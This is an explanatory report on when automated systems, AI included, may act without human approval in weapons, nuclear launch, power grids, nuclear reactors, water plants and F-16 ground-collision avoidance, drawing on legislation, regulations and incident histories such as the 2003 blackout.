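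The hardest problem is wording the rule, because a ban on letting AI decide to launch doesn't cover AI that detects the attack, estimates its size, ranks the possible responses and shows the president the top one with four minutes left. The president would still make the decision, but would rely on the software's assessment, as the Patriot crew did. The 2022 posture review was better worded because it also covered actions critical to informing the decision. But a law that banned AI from everything that informs the president would be too broad, since software might well catch a false alarm that people missed. A more useful rule would require at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on the same software, and people who can explain to the president what that source shows.

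### From the June provisions to the December bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included both subjects in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Several Democratic senators had introduced bills in the preceding days. Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that he added a provision to the defence bill for the same purpose. Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), dealt with design and safety. According to Liang, the committee's text mostly followed a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and included large parts of Kelly's, and the committee's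 Republican majority accepted it.

The committee's text repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies what that involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end an attack. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The text would also turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing.

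None of this requires a person to approve each strike. The power to intervene is a veto, which the operator can use only with enough time and a working radio link. A drone flying through heavy jamming may lose contact with its operator, which is often why it is made autonomous. A strict reading of the text could rule out such weapons, while under a loose reading it would be enough that somebody could have intervened before the link failed, so Congress would need to specify which it means.

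The record-keeping may be the most valuable part. An investigator with the data and logic behind each choice of target could answer the questions about the Iranian school. The text would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let the Pentagon find a bad classification rule before it killed anyone. Testing is the weak point, because the text relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to show that systems work under realistic conditions and against an adapting enemy. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two thirds.

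The committee's text would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June. It is therefore narrower than the 2022 posture review, but unlike the review, it would be law. In its version, the House committee told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind and left the details to the department.

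The negotiated text came out on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described it as a product of its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, don't show what happened to the June provisions. Their list of sections in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains no framework for human judgment and no ban on automated nuclear launch. It does include operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones, and a section on deputy directors for the operational test office.

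That doesn't show that the negotiators dropped the two provisions, because recent defence acts put such matters in later titles. The 2025 statement on nuclear weapons and AI was section 1638, and the 2026 rule on reporting waivers was section 1061. Whether the two provisions survived is unconfirmed, and a claim either way should cite the section number. The wording of any section will matter as much as its presence, because an order to the Pentagon to update its directive, as in the House version, would leave the department to decide what "appropriate" means.

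### A new command and the talks in Geneva

While Congress debates the limits, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons on a larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the leadership of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt set the deadlines two months after Hegseth proposed the command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee was considering a similar body. Liang writes that the committee's draft would require a robotics and autonomous systems command, but according to the committee's own summary, it would only permit one.

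The command proposed in the Senate draft would develop doctrine and joint training, and so would largely decide what human judgment means in practice. It could set one standard for approval requests, collect reports of near misses from every service and train operators to recognise false alarms, all of which the Patriot crews lacked. It would also have a strong interest in showing that autonomous weapons work, so if its officers both promote the weapons and judge whether people still need to approve their use, somebody outside the command should check the evidence.

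Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. In November 2026 they decided to draft rules, though the United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures.

Like the Pentagon and the Senate, whoever drafts the text will have to choose between requiring human judgment and requiring human approval of each strike. The first could win wide support because nearly every country can claim to comply. The second would be clearer, but it would forbid the automatic missile defences that many navies already rely on, so their governments would reject it. Negotiators could avoid the impasse by setting different rules for weapons that intercept missiles and weapons that select people as targets. Directive 3000.09 already uses roughly that distinction to determine which weapons need senior review.

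## Power grids, nuclear plants and water systems

Some equipment in power grids and nuclear plants acts before anyone could read an alarm, while other equipment operates only when an operator orders it. Engineers and regulators decided which equipment would do which, in most cases, long before anyone proposed using AI there. The computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power lines, are called operational technology. How long a person has to decide depends mainly on the physical process. A grid can collapse in seconds, while a change in a water plant may take a day to reach anyone's tap.

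### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Generators on a grid have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. If they produce too little, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. Low frequency can damage turbines, so power plants disconnect from the grid, which makes the shortage worse. Load shedding stops this by disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep power.

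When a grid's frequency falls far enough, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers within about a second. Planning engineers have already chosen the threshold, the size of each block and the circuits to disconnect. This pre-authorisation works well here because frequency is easy to measure and nearly the same across the connected grid, and low frequency almost always has the same remedy.

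Automatically disconnecting customers when frequency falls isn't always the right remedy. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltage rose too high and generators disconnected. Frequency then fell, and relays cut off customers as designed. But disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further, and the grid collapsed.

Operators can also order load shedding, usually when a shortage builds up over minutes or hours. On 15 February 2021, a winter storm shut down so many power plants in Texas that frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. Nine minutes at that level would have caused more generators to disconnect. Operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut off one block of customers after another, and frequency recovered after a little over four minutes. Its lowest point was just above 59.3 hertz, the level at which automatic relays would have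 begun disconnecting customers. The operators succeeded because they knew what was wrong and the utilities could carry out the order quickly. But some of the circuits the utilities cut off supplied gas facilities that fuelled power plants. Someone needs to check what each circuit supplies before a person or a relay disconnects it.

### Cleveland and Akron, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started in northern Ohio, in an area run by the utility FirstEnergy. *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon, could have prevented the blackout.

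| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A power plant near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, and the operators don't notice |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | The second line disconnects |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects for good |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager they seem to be losing the system |
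| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:10:39 onwards | Cleveland is cut off from the wider grid, and relays there shed about 1,300 megawatts within seconds |

Grid operators are supposed to keep the system able to survive the loss of any single line or power plant. FirstEnergy's system lost that ability at 15:05, and under the operating policy of the time the operators had 30 minutes to restore it. They actually had about an hour before the Sammis-Star line failed, but they recognised the emergency only about 20 minutes before the failure.

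Disconnecting customers would have taken up some of those 20 minutes, because FirstEnergy could do it by remote control at only a few places. Its plan for rotating power cuts relied on staff going out to operate switches, which is reasonable in a foreseeable energy shortage but too slow when lines are failing every few minutes. The Task Force wasn't sure enough time remained. In one passage it suggests that by 15:46 even a large load shed might have come too late, but elsewhere it concludes that shedding 1,500 megawatts at any time before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the blackout.

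FirstEnergy's operators had written procedures for overloaded lines and low voltage, which included cutting off customers. They didn't use these procedures because for most of the afternoon they didn't know their system was in trouble. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and called again at 15:19 to confirm the disconnection. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. This was an error of omission, since the operator trusted alarms that had stopped working.

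The operator of the Perry nuclear plant also called to report voltage spikes and said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." But the people in FirstEnergy's control centre seldom shared such warnings with each other. They kept separate handwritten logs, one person worked across the hall from the others, and they had no wall map showing which lines were out. They had also never trained for emergencies on a simulator.

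The regional coordinator, MISO, might have warned them, but its monitoring tool was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off the tool's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch. MISO also lacked clear authority to take the necessary action itself.

The automatic relays didn't help in time because they measured frequency, and the trouble was low voltage and overloaded lines. Cleveland's frequency stayed close to 60 hertz while the city was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid. It collapsed only when the cascade isolated the city. The relays then shed nearly as much load as the operators would have needed to shed to prevent the cascade, but less than five minutes too late.

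Another automatic device, the protective relay on the Sammis-Star line, started the cascade. The line was overloaded but had not touched a tree. The relay measured low voltage and high current, which a short circuit also produces, and disconnected the line. A short circuit needs an immediate response, while an overloaded line can often carry the excess for some minutes. The relay could not distinguish the two, and it acted too fast for anyone to correct it.

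The operators had the authority and the procedures to shed load but lacked the information, and the relays acted instantly on the wrong measurement, so the case doesn't support either more human approval or more automation in general. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, responded by telling regional councils to study relays that shed load when voltage is low. The Task Force supported this and wanted operators to have written guidelines on when such schemes should act.

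Choosing the voltage at which a relay should automatically shed load is difficult. Just before the Sammis-Star failure, voltage at the Star substation was 90.8 percent of normal, and the investigators calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts would have raised it to 95.9 percent. A relay there set to act at 92 percent would have shed load in time, while one set at 90 percent would not yet have acted. But a higher threshold would also cut off customers during more voltage dips that would have passed on their own.

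### Authority to give the order

The 2003 blackout interrupted about 61,800 megawatts of load, 41 times the 1,500 megawatts that the operators needed to shed. If we ignore how long each outage lasts, shedding 1,500 megawatts is worthwhile whenever it has more than about a 2.4 percent chance of preventing a blackout of that size. An operator may still hesitate, because customers will know who cut off their power but not whether doing so prevented a blackout.

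For this reason, the Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines, and asked regulators to say publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. This is sensible where operators hesitate because they fear liability. But nothing in the account of that afternoon suggests that fear of a lawsuit stopped FirstEnergy's operators, who had not yet considered ordering load shedding.

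Compliance with NERC's rules was voluntary in 2003. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and they became enforceable in 2007. The standards require a transmission operator to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others to act. A company that receives such an instruction must follow it unless it physically can't or doing so would break the law, endanger people or damage equipment. Emergency plans must include load shedding that operators can carry out quickly enough to help. The plans must also minimize overlap between the circuits used for manual shedding and those on automatic relays, since disconnecting a circuit manually leaves no load on it for the relays to shed.

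The people who make real-time decisions such as cutting off power to part of a city must hold a NERC certificate. A program can recommend these actions, but it can't hold the certificate. Even a program with an excellent record could act without their approval only if the rules changed or if somebody set it up in advance as a protection scheme, as engineers already do with relays.

### What grid operators want from AI

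Grid operators mostly describe AI as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations so they can make faster, better-informed decisions. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from the US national laboratory NLR, lists assisting the operator and automating repetitive tasks among AI's roles. One NLR project is a tool that runs an AI model on the utility's own premises to help with alarms.

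A tool that interprets alarms could have helped in Ohio, where clues arrived by telephone and nobody put them together. But if it had depended on the alarm software that failed at 14:14, it would have stopped giving warnings too, and operators would have had another reason to think nothing was wrong. It would need its own source of data and an obvious signal when it stopped working.

Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive that utility executives who were sceptical of AI five years earlier now use it in innovative projects, along with drones and cloud computing. This is weak evidence that utilities are ready to give up human approval in the control room, because using AI to inspect a power line from a drone is very different from letting it disconnect the line.

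Sources also disagree somewhat about how to decide which tasks need human approval. A briefing by the International Society of Automation (2025) distinguishes generative AI from classical machine learning and offers regulators "bright-line criteria" for critical infrastructure. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) consider the consequences of each use alongside its benefits. The type of model matters for testing, because a program that can give different answers to the same question is harder to check. But consequences seem the better guide to which actions need approval, since a simple program that opens the wrong breaker does as much harm as a sophisticated one.

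### Why a reactor shuts itself down

The NRC's general design criteria require a reactor's protection system to start automatically when the plant approaches a safety limit. In a common type of reactor, the system cuts power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds.

Reactor shutdowns are automated partly for speed, and partly because an unnecessary shutdown leaves the reactor in a safer state, although the owner loses some electricity sales and the equipment suffers some strain. The designers can therefore set the system to act on fairly weak evidence. A grid has no equivalent safe action, since cutting off customers always harms somebody.

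After a shutdown, the fuel still produces heat and needs cooling for days. Operators have more choices to make at this stage, and usually more time. They may have to work out which pump has failed, whether the water level reading is correct, and whether to use a backup supply now or save it. Designers have automated the first responses to an accident and left many of the later ones to operators, who can combine instrument readings with what a colleague has seen in the turbine hall.

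Operators can also override an automatic safety response. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators cut back the flow from the pumps because an instrument reading led them to think there was too much water in the system, and part of the core melted. Requiring human approval to start the pumps would not have made the accident less likely. A better instrument, or a rule against overriding the pumps without a second indication, would have helped more.

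### Proving that a manual action will work

The safety analysis for an American nuclear plant may rely on an operator doing something by hand, such as opening a valve, if the owner can show that the operator will do it in time. Such an action is called "credited".

NUREG-1852, the NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly, under the range of conditions they might face, with enough spare time to cover errors in the estimates. The plant's owner has to consider whether the crew will get a clear signal, whether smoke or heat will block the route, whether they have lighting, tools and radios, and whether they have practised the procedure.

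Suppose a pump will fail 40 minutes after it loses cooling. An alarm sounds at minute 5, and cooling takes 3 minutes to return after someone opens a backup valve. The crew therefore have 40 − 5 − 3 = 32 minutes to diagnose the fault and open the valve. In a drill, they take 8 minutes to diagnose the fault, 7 to reach the valve and 5 to open it. That totals 20 minutes, leaving 12 to spare.

In a real fire, the crew might take 15 minutes to diagnose the problem because several alarms sound at once, and 14 minutes to reach the valve because smoke blocks the usual route. The total would then be 34 minutes, and the pump would fail. With these invented figures, the action is feasible but not reliable. The owner could add a remote control for the valve, set the alarm to sound earlier, or automate the whole action.

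Other regulators have preferred a simpler rule. German practice has been to design plants so that nobody needs to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident. A fixed limit is easy to check and protects operators from having to improvise under pressure. But it can require expensive automation for an action that any crew could complete in ten minutes, and it offers little reassurance about an action that takes an hour. The American approach fits the action better but depends more on realistic drills, because testing the best crew on a quiet afternoon gives little evidence of how an average crew would perform at three in the morning.

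### Part 53 and plants that need no human action

Some developers are designing reactors that would cool themselves after an accident without help from operators. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, sets out what these developers must prove. The NRC announced the final version in March 2026 as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, it took effect on 29 April 2026, and developers may use it or one of the older routes, Parts 50 and 52.

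Part 53 calls a plant that needs no human action for safety a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The federal government's online code of regulations sets out five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In plainer words, the developer must show that:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident.
2. The risk analysis reaches the same result for every event it covers.
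3. The function allocation assigns no credited safety action to a person.
4. No credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure can credibly require somebody to operate them by hand.
5. The backup layers of protection don't depend on any important human action.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because it covers what people might do wrong as well as what they might fail to do. Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows that a system that needs no help from people can still fail if they can turn it off. Unit 1 had a cooling system that could work for hours without pumps. It started automatically after the earthquake on 11 March 2011, and the operators then switched it on and off, following their procedures, to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. It was off when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, and they couldn't properly restart it.

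People keep several tasks even at a plant that meets all five criteria. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, only licensed operators may handle the controls. Someone with a licence must directly supervise most changes to the core, such as loading fuel, and may have no other duties at the time. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if public safety requires it and nothing within the conditions would obviously work as well, but a licensed operator must approve the departure first.

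The same section allows a plant to change its output to follow demand on the grid if an operator, an automated control system or a specially adjusted protection system can immediately reject a demand that would threaten safety. An automated system can therefore make that decision without an operator. The NRC evidently accepts this when the system can act only to keep the plant within safe limits.

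The operators' licences differ too. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to handle the controls at these plants, so the NRC doesn't have to license each person separately. The plant's owner trains and examines the operators. They must be able to evaluate an emergency and start a shutdown, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*. The owner must also make sure the design still meets the five criteria.

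People are trained to shut down even reactors whose safety doesn't depend on an operator. One explanation is that the public expects somebody to be in charge and the NRC needs somebody to hold responsible. A second, technical reason is that the five criteria apply only to events that the developer has analysed and mistakes that the NRC considers credible. An operator is some protection against whatever both of them missed, though nobody can say how much.

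Reactor developers who see operators as an unnecessary expense will probably press for fewer of them, and the NRC's Part 53 rule gives them a fair way to argue for it. The NRC has specified in advance what evidence would let it stop relying on people for safety actions, which few institutions do. However, that evidence consists of analysis, and no plant has an operating record under Part 53 because nobody could apply under it before the end of April 2026.

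### Why old control rooms stay old

Most American reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, and many still have control rooms full of analogue dials and switches. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, which helps utilities modernise these control rooms, have long described the industry as reluctant to do so. They attribute this mainly to cost, uncertainty about how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will treat digital safety systems, and the risk of being the first to switch.

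These causes reinforce each other. A utility that replaces a safety system has to pay for the equipment, the licensing work and possibly a longer shutdown, and it can't be sure that the NRC will approve the design on the first attempt. The next utility will find all of this easier, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. In 2011, Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina became the first in the country with a fully digital reactor protection system. Digital control was already common in other industries by then.

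Regulators' caution about replacing analogue circuits with software is mostly institutional reluctance, but it has a technical basis. Several copies of the same software can all fail in the same way at the same moment, which is much less likely with separate analogue circuits. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask how a plant would handle such a failure. The backup is often a manual action, so modernising a plant can give its operators a new task to practise.

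An old control room also affects which tasks can be automated later. If a valve has no motor and its position appears only on a dial, software can't operate it or be trained on how operators use it. The task then seems to stay manual for technical reasons, when it does so because of repeated decisions not to pay for upgrades.

### Water plants and the guidance of December 2025

Operators usually have more time to step in at water treatment plants. In February 2021, an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and changed it back. Officials first blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake. The water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and the plant had other checks on water quality.

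When hours are available, a person can review a large change in dose with little trouble, but having to approve every small adjustment would be tedious and would teach operators to click without reading. A sensible arrangement lets the controller adjust the dose within a narrow range, requires approval to change that range, and sets a maximum that nobody can exceed from a keyboard. That maximum would have stopped the Oldsmar change even if nobody had been looking at the screen.

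The most detailed official advice on using AI in such plants is the non-binding *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities the day after its publication, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

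Its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. It says they will probably be used mainly in office systems, on data that the plant sends out, while simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment.

When AI only gives advice, CISA suggests putting its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. For example, if a model predicts that a pump will fail within a month, an engineer reviews the prediction and can compare it with the pump's temperature, vibration or sound. The maintenance team then schedules the work as it would for any other request.

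Such predictions can still waste a lot of engineers' time. CISA tells plants to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pumps are about to fail. A model that detects 90 percent of those but also raises an alarm for 5 percent of the healthy pumps will produce about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. An engineer who finds that about five out of six alarms are false will soon stop checking them.

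AI that directly controls equipment calls for more caution. The guidance advises plants to limit such control unless a person is involved, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and a person can't prevent a problem they haven't noticed. The guidance partly addresses this by asking for points at which the system must bring in a person, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor's reading conflicts with the AI's output. It also advises plants to set performance levels below which control returns to conventional automation.

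That fallback may be more useful than approval. If an AI system starts sending odd instructions to valves, an older controller can take over at once and hold the plant steady while staff investigate. This only works if the plant maintains the old controller and its staff remember how to run things without the AI. CISA lists the loss of manual skills as a risk and recommends training to prevent it.

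Under the guidance, plants should involve operators in "critical" operations but decide for themselves which operations are critical. This is understandable in a document that covers dams, traffic and wastewater, but it may give little help to a small water utility with no AI specialist. Such a utility could start by requiring approval for actions that can hurt people outside the facility, such as changing a chemical limit or opening a dam gate above a river where people may be fishing. For the dam gate, the automated system's main limitation may be that it can't check for people on the riverbank because no camera covers it.

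### Article 14 and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the CISA guidance, is law. It treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure. A program that only forecasts electricity demand would probably fall outside this definition, even though a bad forecast could cause problems for an operator.

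Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act comes closest to requiring approval of each action in its rules for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But an AI system that closes a valve to prevent a burst main could act alone, as long as its overseers could override it and switch it off. If the valve closes in a second, switching the system off would mainly prevent later mistakes.

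These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for the group that includes critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to AKOS.

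Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so the rules for existing systems may matter more than the deadline. The original Act generally exempted high-risk systems already in use unless their design later changed significantly. A utility that installs an AI safety component before the deadline may therefore be able to run it for years without meeting Article 14, which gives the utility a reason to avoid improving it.

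### Six tasks compared

The time budgets below are approximate, and the one for the valve comes from the invented fire example.

| Task | Who acts | Time budget | Reason for human approval | Evidence that would change the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off customers when grid frequency falls | Relays, with settings that engineers approved | About a second | None at the time; waiting could bring down the grid | Records showing that the relays act needlessly or make collapses worse |
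| Cut off customers to relieve overloaded lines | Certified operator, or relays where a utility has fitted them | Minutes to an hour | Local conditions vary, and the rules give operators the authority | Replays of past disturbances in which an automatic scheme acts in time and rarely acts without need |
| Shut down a reactor at a safety limit | Protection system; operators can also do it | Seconds | None; an unnecessary shutdown is safe | A design that stays safe for hours without shutting down |
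| Depart from a nuclear licence condition in an emergency | Plant staff, after a licensed operator approves | Minutes to hours | The law requires it, and nobody can list the cases in advance | No test result alone; the NRC would have to change the rule |
| Open a backup valve during a fire | Operator at the valve | 32 minutes | The plant has no automatic equipment for it | Timed drills in which slower crews miss the deadline |
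| Change the permitted chemical dose at a water plant | Controller, after an operator approves | Hours | A faulty sensor could mislead the software, and a wrong dose could poison people | A long trial with independent sensors and deliberately introduced faults |

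## Changing the assignment as evidence comes in

Suppose a water utility's software could change the permitted chemical dose by itself, but an operator still approves every change. After a good year, the manager feels confident enough to drop the approval. Such confidence tends to grow with each month without problems, even if the software has faced nothing difficult. It is safer to give the software more freedom in stages, and to write down beforehand which results would justify taking or reversing each step.

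### Four stages of a handover

The numbers and time limits here are invented for the water plant. A task with more at stake would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the task back |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs alongside the operator, with no effect on the plant | 300 decisions in a row, some with faulty sensors, and no dangerous dose | A dangerous dose restarts the count |
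| Software proposes and the operator approves | An independent recheck finds few errors, and operators catch most planted ones | A dangerous proposal that an operator approved |
| Software announces a change and makes it after an hour unless stopped | Operators stop planted errors in time, including at night | A wrong change that nobody stopped |
| Software acts alone within a fixed range of doses | Continuing audits, since there is no further stage | A harmful dose, or a failed alarm or limit |

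While the software runs in parallel, the operator should decide without seeing its answer. Someone else should then judge the disagreements, because the operator may be wrong. If 300 of the software's decisions include no dangerous dose, the utility can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its decisions would be dangerous. At two decisions a day, that takes five months. But parallel running doesn't show how the plant would respond to the software's actions. A controller that overcorrects, raising the dose too far and then cutting it too far, may look fine while only the operator's decisions take effect.

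At the approval stage, a high approval rate proves little, so the utility needs the independent recheck and the planted errors. The veto stage tests whether people notice an announcement in time to veto the action. If they usually don't, the software is effectively acting alone, and the utility should ask for the evidence that would justify letting it do so.

The limits at the last stage should match the conditions in which the utility collected its evidence. If the software ran only from May to September, the utility has no evidence that it can handle winter water.

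The utility should also fix the length of each trial in advance. A manager who checks the results every week and ends the trial after the first good stretch will sometimes promote a bad system that did well by chance.

These rules make it much easier to take a task from the machine than to give it one, and engineers can fairly object that nobody takes a task from people after one mistake. If operators set a harmful dose once in 1,000 changes and the software does so once in 10,000, a single software failure justifies suspending the software while somebody finds the cause, but not returning the task to operators permanently. That decision should depend on both error rates.

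Bara's framework for office and software teams, which is still untested, has similar reversible tiers and sets numerical criteria for moving between them. Bara also expects that the better an AI system performs, the harder it will be to justify checking it. This is a good reason to leave decisions about changing tiers to someone who doesn't gain from finishing the handover early.

### A recovery that leaves no time to ask

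The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control from the pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. When a properly working aircraft crashes this way, pilots call it controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, an account by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

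Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the system works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The system locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain, projects the flight path and compares it with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

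The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because earlier warning systems gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off. Pilots can turn off Auto GCAS too, and if it kept interrupting low-level flights, they would soon do so and lose its protection.

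To find out when a recovery would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety at that moment. They concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery only if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond properly to a warning. Any warning early enough to be useful would therefore come too early for pilots to tolerate, so the designers automated the recovery.

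The time available for approval is thus minus half a second, so Auto GCAS could not have gone through the two middle stages of the handover. The pilot pre-authorises its recoveries by leaving it switched on. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the recovery begins. A pilot who notices them can pull up first, and can also override the recovery, but an unconscious pilot can do neither.

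### Thirty years to reach the fleet

The Air Force began testing an early version in 1984 and started fitting the system to its F-16 fleet in September 2014. The history by Niedober and colleagues lets us roughly divide those thirty years into periods.

| Period | What happened | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1992 | The first version works in only some flight conditions; engineers add a digital terrain map from 1990 | Technical |
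| 1992–1998 | Air Force money runs out, Sweden joins the work, and a version for all flight conditions flies in 1998 | Both |
| 1998–2006 | Demonstrations succeed, but the service doesn't fund the system for the fleet | Institutional |
| 2006–2014 | A funded programme finishes the research, tests the system and fits it to production aircraft | Engineering |

By this estimate, reluctance accounts for about eight of the thirty years, or up to fourteen if it also caused the delays of the mid-1990s. The last eight years of engineering would have been needed anyway, but they could have started earlier.

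Terrain data limited the system at first. The original version used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground below the aircraft and gives little warning of a mountain ahead. The digital map solved that problem on the test aircraft. However, only some F-16s had the digital computers the system needed, and Lockheed Martin expected the older Block 30 aircraft to receive it in 2020, years after the newer ones.

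Shapiro's article *Point of Recovery*, in the Air Force's own magazine, makes reluctance look more important. It describes the system as fully functional in the early 1990s, when the Air Force halted the programme because of data on crashes by disoriented pilots. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that data in 2003 and found it unusable because it counted accidents without the hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

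In May 2003 the defence secretary told the armed services to halve their accidents. A 2005–06 study for the Pentagon found that added warning systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. Mapes estimated that every dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. The programme that put the system in the fleet started with $2.5 million, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the earlier delay.

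Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, heard other reasons for the delay from 15 test pilots who had flown the system. The pilots said that combat equipment got money before safety equipment, and that some people in the Air Force believed "CFIT (controlled flight into terrain) weeds out the weak", meaning that good pilots don't crash and so don't need the system. Supporters responded that it would improve combat ability as well as safety. The test pilots also expected older pilots, who held many of the decision-making posts, to be the slowest to trust it. That is the test pilots' opinion, and their seniors might have explained the delay differently.

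The wait left some crews without automatic recovery. In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer, died when their jet flew into the ground. It didn't have the system, although the Air Force was demonstrating it that year. A later commander of George's squadron said that an automatic recovery could have saved them, according to the U.S. Air Force.

### What pilots thought before and after

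Before Auto GCAS reached the fleet, most of the people who had worked on it were willing to let it act without asking. Koltai and colleagues found that 64 percent of the test pilots would accept step 7 of the ten-step scale, at which the machine acts and then reports. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, and 80 percent chose the same step. The pilots with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings.

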